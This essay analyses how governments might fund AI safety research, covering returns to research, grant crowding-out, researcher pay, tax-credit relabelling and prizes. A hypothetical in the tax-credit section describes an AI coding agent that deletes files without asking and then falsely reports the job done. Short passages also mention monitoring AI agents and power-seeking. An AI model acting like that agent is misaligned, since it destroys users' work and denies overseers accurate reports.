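Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, 2020) estimated the return on research across the whole US economy. Suppose the United States stopped all research for a year and lost that year's growth in income per person, about 1.8%, so that income was 1.8% lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5%, that loss is worth 36% of a year's GDP, while the research would have cost about 2.7%. Each dollar of research therefore returns about $13. This assumes that all growth comes from research and arrives immediately, but Jones and Summers found it hard to get the return below $4 even with cautious assumptions.

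Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied public funding directly in *The Returns to Government R&D*, using large changes in five federal agencies' budgets since the Second World War that were not responses to the state of the economy. Increases in non-defence research funding raised business productivity, but only after roughly a decade. A later version of the paper puts the implied return at 140% to 210%. They found no comparable gain from defence research.

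These results make it very likely that companies do too little research overall. They are much weaker evidence about safety research, because its main benefit is preventing harm, and harm that never happens doesn't appear in productivity figures. Mohsin (2026), in *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*, warns that studies of research funding rarely establish what would have happened without the funding, and that their results depend heavily on assumptions.

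### Whether grants replace private money

The best evidence on crowding out comes from grant programs in which officials ranked the applicants. Firms just above the funding cut-off should closely resemble firms just below it, so any later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

Sabrina Howell used this method in *Financing Innovation* (2017) to study US Department of Energy grants to small businesses. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and led to more patents and higher revenue. The effects were largest for firms that were short of money. Howell concludes that the grants worked by paying for prototypes. Later grants of about $1 million to the same kinds of firms achieved much less.

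An earlier study of the same federal programme by Scott Wallsten (2000), however, found that each dollar of grants replaced about a dollar of firms' own research spending. The two studies measured different outcomes, and a firm could attract investors without increasing its research budget. Howell's comparison is more convincing because the firms that narrowly missed a grant show what the winners would probably have done without one.

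Larger programmes can also attract private money. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied defence research in rich countries. When governments paid for 10% more research in an industry, companies in that industry increased their own research spending by about 5% to 6%.

None of this evidence concerns companies like the leading AI developers. Howell's grants helped small firms that couldn't otherwise afford a prototype. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's stock market filing. A $1 million grant to Anthropic would therefore probably pay for work it already planned. The same grant could determine whether a university group or a small non-profit does a project.

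Safety funders could use their own grants to test how much research firms would do without public money. Mohsin notes that agencies could track rejected applicants but rarely do. The UK AI Security Institute could record how it ranks proposals, then check two years later which rejected projects went ahead anyway. If most did, its grants would be adding little. The test would miss some benefits, because rejected applicants can learn from results winners publish.

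### What developers already spend

Developers disclose little about their safety budgets. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not state how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did warn investors in the prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that its returns are unclear.

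The 6% of research computing that Anthropic devoted to safety in one week of July 2026 allows a rough estimate of its annual spending on safety computing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter. If half of that went on AI research, 6% would be about $1.2 billion a year, some 11 times what the British, American and Canadian institutes together have had. If research used only a tenth, the figure would be $240 million, still about twice what the institutes have had. There seems to be no comparable figure for OpenAI or Google.

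This makes it hard to argue that developers would do no safety research without public money. A better argument for subsidies is that developers choose work that suits them and avoid steps that would help their rivals. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators into the company regardless of what other developers do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry slows down too.

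### Sorting safety work by who benefits

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into 11 kinds of work. They asked whether each kind would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. The table gives their counts for seven of the kinds, with a rough judgement of how much public money would add.

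| Safety work | Developer's own reason to pay | Share of papers | What a subsidy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Makes products more helpful, often quickly | 39% | Little |
| Reliability in unusual situations | Opens up uses such as surgery and driving | 13% | Little |
| Understanding models' inner workings | Attracts staff and may lead to better designs | 24% | Some |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Reassures the public and satisfies regulators | 11% | A lot, if the tests are independent |
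| Preventing AI from seeking power | Weak, because it may make AI agents less useful | 4% | A lot |
| New designs that are safe from the start | Weak, because any benefit is distant | 3% | A lot |
| Preventing accidents between AI systems | Weak, because several companies may share the blame | 0% | A lot |

Counting papers understates some private work. Companies may, for example, keep research on resisting attacks secret because publishing it could help attackers. Each category also combines different kinds of work. Training on human feedback includes both methods that improve today's chatbots and more speculative ones, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on the methods that produce benefits soonest, so a subsidy could still add to the research in the first row.

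Developers have good reasons to fund tests for dangerous abilities, but they also have reasons to make those tests easy to pass. Crowding out therefore matters less for these tests than for other safety research, because the government is paying for independence as well as research.

Developers' incentives can also change quickly. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three companies on controlling AI systems that might not do what their developers intend. Two years later, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic was monitoring more than 30,000 AI agents on its internal platform and had blocked about one in every 47,000 of their decisions. A company that runs AI agents on its own systems has an obvious reason to control them, so a subsidy for this work probably adds less than it would have in 2024. Funders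 should therefore review what developers are doing before each round of grants.

A subsidy adds most when the benefits go mainly to people outside the market, the researchers are short of money, and they publish their results. LawZero's attempt to build AI differently meets these conditions better than a large developer's work on chatbot errors, and insurers are unlikely to fund LawZero's work. A developer seeking public money for its reliability work could rename it safety research.

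Suppose a reliability project would bring benefits of 30 and a project to protect strangers would bring benefits of 15, at the same cost. If the developer would do only the first project without a grant, a grant for it adds nothing, while a grant for the second adds 15. But companies may also neglect a topic because nobody has a promising idea for it. Delaney and colleagues deliberately did not judge how promising each kind of research was, so a gap in their table justifies looking for good projects but not funding whatever applicants propose.

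## What an extra pound or dollar of funding buys

A government that has found a neglected topic still has to work out how much research its money will buy. Most of the money pays for researchers, and the rest pays for computing, security checks, buildings and the staff who choose and supervise projects. Some things a programme needs, such as early access to a company's newest model, may not be for sale. The cost per researcher can also rise as a programme grows, because it has to outbid other employers for a small group of people.

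### The $84 million estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the US AI standards centre needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top step of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, which brings the cost of each post to about $350,000 a year. The 1.8 ratio comes from the accounts of NIST, the centre's parent agency.

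Dividing IFP's figure for each group of tasks by $350,000 gives a rough number of posts:

| Task | Annual cost | Approximate posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run the tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |

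These tasks cost $52 million. IFP assumes one support post for every six to ten technical ones, which adds $8.7 million. It then adds 10% for other overheads, followed by 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The sum is about $79 million, so the remaining $5 million is probably for leadership or other posts that the ratios leave out.

Some of these assumptions are doubtful. The 1.8 multiplier already includes running costs, so adding 10% for overheads may count some of them twice and inflate the total by about $7 million. But IFP acknowledges that using one salary for everyone understates the cost of senior technical staff. The computing budget of just over $5 million a year also looks small. Anthropic spends roughly that much on computing in an hour, and finding out what a model can do often means trying many set-ups.

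IFP also estimates that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million. It would still test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The other $58 million would buy more frequent and thorough tests, closer work with intelligence agencies and a bigger role in international standards. Congress should judge that $58 million separately, because the first $26 million probably buys the most valuable work.

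IFP defends the full budget by noting that it equals the price of one F-35 fighter jet, but this comparison doesn't show what the centre would achieve. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it matched Britain's share of government spending. That seems too high, because the UK institute's £66 million is about 0.005% of Britain's total public spending, and the same share of the US federal budget would be around $350 million.

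### Sixty grants from 800 applications

The Alignment Project, the British-led grant programme mentioned earlier, shows how much outside researchers cost and how many want funding. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The funding totalled £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. British taxpayers paid only part of this, since OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and other companies, charities and governments also contributed.

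Some of the £27 million may be cloud computing credits instead of cash. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that the programme began with £5 million of credits for Amazon's cloud service. If the total includes these credits, the average project received about £370,000 in cash and £80,000 in credits.

Comparable programmes turn away a similar share of applicants. The institute's earlier grants for protecting infrastructure and public services drew over 300 applications for 20 awards of up to £200,000, according to *Strengthening AI resilience*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants totalling a little over $5 million, an average of roughly $460,000.

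The 41 shortlisted proposals that the Alignment Project rejected are better evidence that good proposals go unfunded than its high overall rejection rate. The first stage asked for only a few short statements, so people with weak ideas lost little by applying. Shortlisted applicants then had a month to improve their proposals with help from the institute's researchers. Funding all 41 at the average grant size would have cost another £18 million. However, the institute hasn't published how many of them failed on quality and how many because the money ran out.

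The programme's growth is a better guide to what extra funding buys. The programme launched with £15 million, which at the average award would have paid for 33 projects. The extra £12 million paid for about 27 more, all of which the reviewers considered worth funding. When the government announced the awards in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute later wrote on its page for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

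The programme could probably have spent somewhat more without lowering its standards much. Funding the whole shortlist would have cost about £45 million. But to spend ten times its actual budget on projects of the same size, it would have had to fund about 600, including some 500 that didn't make the shortlist. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion over ten years would pay for roughly 1,700 such projects a year, more than twice the number of applications. A larger fund would attract more applicants and could support bigger projects, but a government that tried to reach $1 billion in its first year would probably waste much of it.

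### The cost of a research-year

A research-year is one person doing research full time for a year, and its cost depends heavily on the employer. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised research associate posts at about £45,500 to £51,500. The UK AI Security Institute's advertisement for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* lists £65,000 to £145,000 for most recruits. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist* advertisement lists £260,000 to £370,000 for alignment researchers in London.

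The table adds employer's taxes, pension contributions and 20% for overheads, the simplest rate that *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allows. It assumes a 10% pension contribution where the employer hasn't published one. The last column shows how many research-years £22 million would buy at each price.

| Employer | Typical salary | Cost of a research-year | Research-years for £22 million |
|---|---|---|---|
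| Alan Turing Institute, research associate | £48,500 | £72,000 | 306 |
| UK AI Security Institute, middle pay band | £110,000 | £172,000 | 128 |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | £315,000 | £472,000 | 47 |

Actual awards are close to the first row once they include some computing and travel. The Canadian awards are C$165,000 (about £90,000) a year each, and Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that its two winners also get computing. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a German award that pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. If that team received the programme's usual maximum of £1 million, each of its ten research-years cost £100,000.

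One experienced researcher may achieve more than six beginners, especially on a problem that nobody yet knows how to approach, so a cheaper research-year isn't always better value. But a funder that budgets for university salaries and then recruits from AI companies will get far fewer people than it expected.

Other constraints are harder to see in a budget. The biology post requires the highest level of British security vetting, which normally means about ten years of residence in the country, so the institute has fewer candidates to choose from. Its staff can study some models before release, but only under agreements with the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* proposes a consortium in which the government pays for staff while companies contribute computing, engineers and access to their models.

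Applying for grants also takes up research time. If each of the 800 Alignment Project applicants spent three working days on the first stage, and each of the 101 shortlisted spent another 15, their applications would have taken about 18 research-years, or 6% of the 306 that the programme's cash could buy at university rates. Winners also report on milestones to receive their monthly payments, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. These checks are reasonable for a £1 million award but would take up too much of a £50,000 one.

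### When research money becomes higher pay

Some of the extra money may buy no research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, the economist Austan Goolsbee (1998) argued that much of US government research spending went into higher pay. Most research spending is salaries, and the number of scientists can't grow quickly because training takes years. So when the government spends more, employers compete for the same people and drive up their pay.

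Goolsbee tested this with pay data from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households. When government research spending rose, so did scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Postrel reports in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such increase. This makes it less likely that the raises came from a strong economy lifting everyone's pay.

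Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme that seemed to buy $100 of extra research bought about $67 to $77. Government funding also raised costs for companies that received none, because they had to pay their scientists more to keep them.

Later studies suggest that the effect on pay is often smaller. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, whose work on defence research is discussed above, found that companies' extra spending reflected more research jobs and not just higher pay. In *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (2013), Boris Lokshin and Pierre Mohnen found that researchers' pay rose by about 1% when the share of pay covered by a Dutch tax break rose by 10%, for example from 20% to 22%. These studies cover much larger workforces than that of AI safety research, so pay in this field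 could rise more.

### Bidding against AI developers

Suppose a safety programme has a budget of £100 million and employs 1,000 researchers at £100,000 each. Its budget rises by 10%, and competition for staff raises pay by 4%. The programme can now employ 1,058 people at £104,000, so it gets 5.8% more research for 10% more money. Of the extra £10 million, £4 million pays for raises for the original 1,000 researchers. Each additional researcher therefore costs the programme about £173,000, compared with a salary of £104,000.

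Extra funding buys more research if the programme also buys things whose price doesn't change. If pay is only 70% of its budget and the rest goes on computing, a 4% rise in pay raises total costs by 2.8%. The programme then gets 7% more research.

The result is worse if other safety teams have fixed budgets. If those teams also employ 1,000 people at £100,000, the 4% pay rise forces them to cut about 38 posts. The field as a whole gains only about 19 researchers for the government's £10 million, or one for every £520,000.

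Today's public programmes are probably too small to affect the pay of AI researchers in general. Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. At $62.5 million a year, that exceeds the $52 million that IFP budgets for nearly 150 posts. Goolsbee studied a period when the government funded a large part of American research, whereas in AI, companies set researchers' pay.

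A 4% increase is more plausible for the small group with a record in safety research, since different funders often choose the same people. Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the German project's leaders, also received $1 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026). A second grant can pay for a larger team but doesn't give its leader more time to supervise it.

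Governments often can't raise pay even when they have the money. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that federal pay limits would probably prevent the US government from keeping hundreds of AI security specialists at market salaries. Under a pay limit, a bigger budget may lead to unfilled posts or less experienced recruits instead of higher salaries. The paper suggests arrangements for bringing in outside experts quickly during a crisis. Those could work, but they wouldn't sustain a research programme.

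Many people will accept lower pay for public work. The top salary at the UK AI Security Institute is a little over half the lowest salary in Anthropic's range, yet the institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If these recruits did safety research in their previous jobs, hiring them makes the research more independent but doesn't immediately create more of it. Funders could find out how much research they are adding by recording where each new researcher worked before.

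Short grants make it harder to bring in new people. According to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the AI Security Institute recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the programme in general. It also wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. Applicants objected that this left no time to recruit, and the institute replied that they could build recruitment into their timetables. A six-month grant will still mostly buy the time of people who already have jobs, so a funder that wants new researchers should offer longer grants and announce them well in advance.

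### Training more researchers

If a shortage of researchers is turning research money into higher pay, governments could pay to train more. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001), the economist Paul Romer criticised American policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would produce enough of them.

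The Federation of American Scientists' proposal includes a fellowship for doctoral students and researchers who recently finished their doctorates. It would also recruit researchers for fixed terms to run small, fast grants. The programme would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants, or could start as a pilot of $5 million to $10 million.

If half of the $40 million paid for doctoral places at $100,000 a year, it would support 200 students at a time. With a four-year doctorate, about 50 would finish each year, and none before the fifth year of the programme. That is a long wait in a fast-changing field. AI companies would hire some of the graduates, but those hires would still ease the competition for staff, and some would work on safety.

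Retraining people from other fields is quicker. The Alignment Project's winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how to design rules for AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are trying to make AI training more predictable. AI companies probably compete less for economists than for machine-learning engineers, so hiring economists should push up salaries less.

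The programme does little to train newcomers, however. Its rules exclude training costs because teams are expected to have the skills already. It can pay doctoral students for work on a project but won't fund a full four-year doctorate. These rules make sense for a grant meant to produce quick results. A government that wants the field to keep growing needs a separate training budget, and should start it several years before the larger research budget that depends on it.

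### When AI does part of the research

AI can also relieve the shortage of researchers. Anthropic has said that Claude drives over 25% of its research and development. If public programmes can use AI in the same way, each project will need fewer people and more computing power.

Suppose a team of ten researchers costs £1 million in pay and £200,000 in computing for experiments. AI agents then do half of the researchers' work, at a cost of £30,000 for each research-year they replace. The project now costs £500,000 for five researchers, £150,000 for the agents and £200,000 for the experiments. The total falls from £1.2 million to £850,000, and pay falls from 83% of the total to 59%.

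A rise in pay would then offset less of the extra funding. If the budget grew by 10% and pay rose by 4%, the funder would get about 6.5% more research with the original team and about 7.5% more with the agents. This assumes that the price of computing stays the same, which is optimistic when AI companies are buying so much of it.

The saving is smaller if people have to check everything the agents do. Checking is hard in safety research, where a plausible result can hide an important mistake, and experts who can do it may become even more expensive. The companies also get the best models first, so public researchers may have to do without them or rely on donated access. IFP's 8% allowance for computing could therefore become outdated quickly, so funders could let grant holders move money between staff and computing without applying again.

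### The marginal value of public funds

A government that knows how much research its money will buy still has to compare that research with other uses of the money. Economists often do this with the marginal value of public funds, which is a policy's benefit to the people who receive it divided by its net cost to the government. If a programme costs £100 million, gives people benefits worth £300 million and later raises an extra £20 million in tax, its value is 300 / 80, or 3.75. If extra tax revenue covers the whole cost, economists treat the value as infinite.

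Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser compared 133 American policies in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (2020). Programmes for adults typically scored between 0.5 and 2. Spending on the health and education of poor children scored above 5 on average, and many of those programmes paid for themselves.

Ordinary research could also score very well. Jones and Summers found it hard to produce an estimate of the return on research below $4 per dollar spent. If the government collected a quarter of that $4 in tax, it would recover the full dollar. If the return were only $2, it would recover 50 cents and people would keep $1.50, which is three times the government's net cost of 50 cents, for a score of 3. These scores rest on average returns, so the next project may well score lower.

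Safety research may not bring in much tax, because its main benefit is preventing harm. There seems to be no published estimate of its marginal value of public funds. A grant for work that a developer would have done anyway has a value of 1 on this measure, since the developer gains exactly what the government pays.

A programme should score above 1, because raising taxes causes losses beyond the money people pay. For example, people may work less or rearrange their affairs to avoid a tax. Charles Ballard, John Shoven and John Whalley estimated in 1985 that each extra dollar of US tax revenue caused between 17 and 56 cents of such losses. In its 1992 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to check their results with the cost of public spending multiplied by 1.25. On that basis, a programme should score at least 1.25.

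The cost of taxation makes little difference to the case for a small programme. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, $10 billion of AI spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. Adding 25% for the cost of taxation raises that threshold to about 1 in 52,000. For anyone unsure whether the true effect is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1 million, that uncertainty matters much more than the tax adjustment.

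### Choosing projects until the next one fails

A funder can use these figures to set a budget. It estimates each project's cost, its benefit and the chance that someone else would fund it, then ranks the projects by the benefit that each pound of grant would add. It funds them in that order and stops when the next project would add less than £1.25 per pound. The numbers in this example are invented:

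| Project | Cost | Expected benefit | Chance it would happen anyway | Added benefit per pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests for dangerous abilities | £2m | £12m | 20% | £4.80 |
| A new AI design | £5m | £15m | 10% | £2.70 |
| Proofs about future systems | £1m | £2m | 10% | £1.80 |
| A second team running similar tests | £4m | £5m | 10% | £1.13 |
| Fewer chatbot errors | £3m | £12m | 95% | £0.20 |

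The funder should support the first three, so the right budget is £8 million. The chatbot project has a large benefit, but the developer would almost certainly pay for it anyway. The second testing team does useful work, but much of it repeats what the first team has already done.

Rising pay can change whether a project is worth funding. If the funder is already large enough that each extra research-year costs £173,000 instead of £100,000, the proofs project adds only about £1.04 per pound and no longer passes. A government might still fund it if it counted the higher pay as a benefit to researchers, which would raise the figure to about £1.44, but few ministers would defend a safety budget on the grounds that it raised researchers' pay.

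Estimates of the benefits are mostly guesses, so they can't support precise figures. Reviewers may still agree on how to rank the projects when they disagree about what each is worth in pounds. They could rank the proposals before knowing the budget and mark the point below which they wouldn't fund a project even if they had the money.

Honest answers about which projects would happen without a subsidy are harder to get. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund asks for research that wouldn't otherwise occur, according to the institute's *Grants* page, but applicants have an incentive to say theirs qualifies. Officials may also prefer low-risk projects that make their programme look successful. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten argues that governments should stop rewarding officials for funding work that firms would do without help, but admits such a system would be hard to run.

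A funder can correct its mistakes by adjusting its budget each year. If the weakest projects it funded still look well worth their cost, and good ones narrowly missed funding, it should ask for more money. If it had to fund proposals that its own reviewers doubted, it should spend less the next year or put the money saved into training.

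## Which form of subsidy works best

A government with £10 million for safety research can give it to a university, hire its own researchers, cut a developer's tax bill or promise a reward for a result. How much the money achieves depends mostly on whether it pays for work that would not otherwise happen, whether officials can define and check that work, whether they can predict the cost, and how soon the work starts.

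For most AI safety research, project grants and public institutes do best on these tests, and tax credits do worst. The table gives a rough judgement of each form.

| Form | Does it buy new work? | Can officials check it? | Is the cost predictable? | How soon does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Often, if the team is short of money | Yes, project by project | Yes | Months |
| Public institute | Usually | Yes, officials direct the staff | Yes | Days or weeks, once it exists |
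| Tax credit | Partly, but it also pays for existing work | Poorly | No | Quickly, but checks come years later |
| Prize for a stated result | Yes, if the goal is hard | Only if the goal is clear | Yes | Years |
| Promise to buy a future product | Yes, if nobody would build it otherwise | Only if the product is clear | Yes, up to a cap | Years |
| Matching private contributions | Partly | Contributors make most of the choices | Only with a cap | Months |
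| Free computing | Yes, if users couldn't afford it | The amount, but not always the purpose | Yes | Weeks, if the machines exist |

### Grants, and how much of the cost they cover

A project grant pays a named team to do the work described in its proposal. Officials can read the proposal first, and the most they can lose is the amount of the award. Howell's study of small American firms is good evidence that grants lead to additional work when applicants are short of money.

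Many grants to companies cover only part of the cost. A British programme for AI datasets and automated laboratories typically pays up to 50% for commercial projects, and up to 70% in some cases where private investors contribute. It pays up to 100% if the results are openly accessible, according to GrantFinder's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Open to UK Organisations* (2026).

Asking a firm to pay half the cost works well for research that helps the firm, but badly for research that mainly protects other people. Suppose a project costs £2 million. With a 50% grant the firm pays £1 million, so it applies only if the project is worth at least that much to it. If the project is worth £1.5 million to the firm, it will do the project with the grant but not without it. If the project is worth only £200,000 to the firm, because nearly all the benefit goes to other people, the firm won't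 apply. Governments should therefore usually pay the full cost of projects that mainly benefit others, and require the team to publish the results.

Funders can limit their losses by paying in stages. UKRI, Britain's main research funding agency, is giving two new AI laboratories about £8 million each, with more to follow after an assessment in autumn 2026. Funders can also make small, quick grants, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* recommends. It cites an earlier US programme in which more than 10% of projects led to transformative results. Without a comparison group, that figure doesn't show that quick grants did better than slow ones.

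### Institutes that do the work themselves

A public institute employs its own researchers, so the government can reassign them without holding a new competition. This matters most when a company releases a powerful model. The UK AI Security Institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A grant competition would have taken longer. The Alignment Project, for example, gave shortlisted applicants a month just to improve their proposals.

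The institute was also the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing. A university team with a grant would probably not have had that access, so the institute's work was unlikely to replace someone else's.

No study seems to compare what institutes and grant programmes achieve for the same money. Institutes take time to build and are poor at pursuing many unusual ideas at once, because one management chooses the topics. They suit testing and other work that governments need repeatedly, while grants suit exploratory research. An institute's staff can also judge grant proposals, as the British institute's researchers do.

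### What Chinese firms renamed as research

A tax credit lowers a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on a qualifying activity. Companies, rather than officials, choose the projects, and they can start at once. But the credit also pays for work the company was already doing.

Suppose a developer spends £100 million a year on safety research, and a 20% credit persuades it to spend £120 million. The government pays £24 million for £20 million of new work. If the developer also starts calling £30 million of its product work "safety", which economists call relabelling, the government pays £30 million for the same new work.

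In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured relabelling in a Chinese tax programme. Firms whose research spending passed a set share of sales paid 15% corporate tax on all their profits instead of the standard 25%. From 2008 the threshold was 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones.

A threshold like this makes the last bit of spending needed to reach it extremely valuable. Suppose a large firm has sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 30 million, and spends 2.9% of its sales on research. Another 300,000 yuan of research spending would bring it to 3% and save it about 3 million yuan in tax. The firm could get there by hiring a researcher or by relabeling 300,000 yuan of office costs as research.

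Chen and colleagues used tax returns to study a programme that firms could join only if their research spending passed certain thresholds. Far more firms than expected reported spending just above those thresholds. Foreign-owned firms showed this pattern only after a 2008 reform gave them a stronger reason to join. In 2011 the programme raised reported research spending by 25% among large firms, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

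Part of the increase was real. But Chinese accounts list research as an administrative expense, and other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the threshold, as one would expect if firms were relabelling other costs as research. Chen and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled. That figure depends on the model, but the drop in other expenses is visible without it.

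Even with relabelling, Chen and colleagues calculate that the programme would break even for society if doubling average research spending across the economy raised other firms' productivity by 6.9%, and many studies find larger effects. They also find that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit when relabelling is easy, because inspectors can concentrate on fewer claimants. This advantage would be small for AI safety, since there are only a handful of leading developers to inspect.

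### What random checks found in Britain

Britain's research tax reliefs have no such threshold, and false claims were common there too. The tax authority, HMRC, first estimated error and fraud at 3.6% of the cost for 2020–21, then raised the estimate to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, after inspecting a random sample of claims. Most of this was probably not deliberate fraud, because ICAEW's *HMRC*, a summary by an accountancy body, reports that fewer than 10% of claims showed signs of it. But 25% of the claims contained no qualifying research.

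The rate rose to 17.6% the following year, according to HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024). The report gives the example of a small restaurant whose adviser persuades it to claim for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000 and pays the adviser £1,600, but a year later it must repay the full £4,000 with interest.

HMRC increased its compliance staff from about 100 to over 500, demanded more information with each claim and stopped most payments through advisers. The rate of error and fraud in R&D tax credit claims fell to 9.9% in 2022–23 (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks*, 2025) and to 6.4% in 2023–24 (ABGI UK, *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26*, 2026). For 2025–26, HMRC (2026) expects 5.3%, or £475 million. That is still about seven times the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget, and large enough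 that the national auditor qualified his opinion on the accounts.

The British record shows that governments can reduce relabelling, but the checks require many staff and took an average of 246 days in 2023–24. The cost of the relief is also hard to predict, because companies file claims at least two years after they spend the money. HMRC recently lowered its estimate of what small firms had claimed for 2023–24 by about £920 million, according to ABGI UK.

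Most of the error and fraud was in the tax credit scheme for small firms, where the rate reached 25.8% in 2021–22, compared with 4.6% in the scheme that large companies use. A safety credit would go mainly to large AI developers, whose accountants might keep the rate low but couldn't settle what counts as safety.

### Why safety is harder to define than research

An inspector decides whether work is research by asking whether the team was trying to find out something that specialists didn't already know. Developing a new soup for a restaurant usually fails this test. To classify work as safety research, the inspector also has to ask what it is for, and the same experiment can have several purposes.

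Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes software. The agent sometimes deletes files without asking, then reports that it has finished the job. The company spends £5 million training it to ask first and to report honestly. The company could accurately describe this work as safety research, because people can't control an AI system that hides what it has done, or as product development, because customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files. An inspector could reject the restaurant's claim because it was wrong, but would have no grounds to reject this one, even though the company would have done the work anyway.

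A narrower definition would help. The government could give the tax credit only for tests on a published list, or only for research that the company publishes in full. But officials would then be choosing the topics, as they do with grants, and avoiding that is the main attraction of a tax credit. The credit would also miss many of the researchers for whom public money makes the most difference, because universities and non-profits usually pay little or no corporate tax.

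### Prizes and promises to buy

A prize pays whoever achieves a stated result, so the government pays nothing for failed attempts. Britain's October 2026 AI package includes £15 million for an AI challenge prize, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

Prizes can put off the people they are meant to attract. If five equally good teams compete for a single £15 million prize, each can expect to win £3 million on average. None would start a project that costs £5 million, even though the prize is three times that. Teams also have to pay for the work before they know whether they have won, which favours large companies over university groups.

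The bigger difficulty with prizes is stating the goal. "Make AI safe" is too vague, and a score on a safety test can be easy to game. Prizes make more sense for finding faults, because officials can check a researcher's claim to have broken a model's safeguards by repeating the attack.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. It is meant to solve what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a company could build a tool for testing AI models for £20 million and then run each test for £10,000. Once the tool exists, the government can offer just over £10,000 a test, and the company will accept because the £20 million is already spent. The company foresees this and never builds the tool. If the government instead commits in advance to buy 1,000 tests at £35,000 each, the company earns £25 million above its running costs, which covers the £20 million.

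The best-known advance market commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, according to NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations*. Manufacturers received a top-up on each sale and accepted a price cap. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies developed three vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

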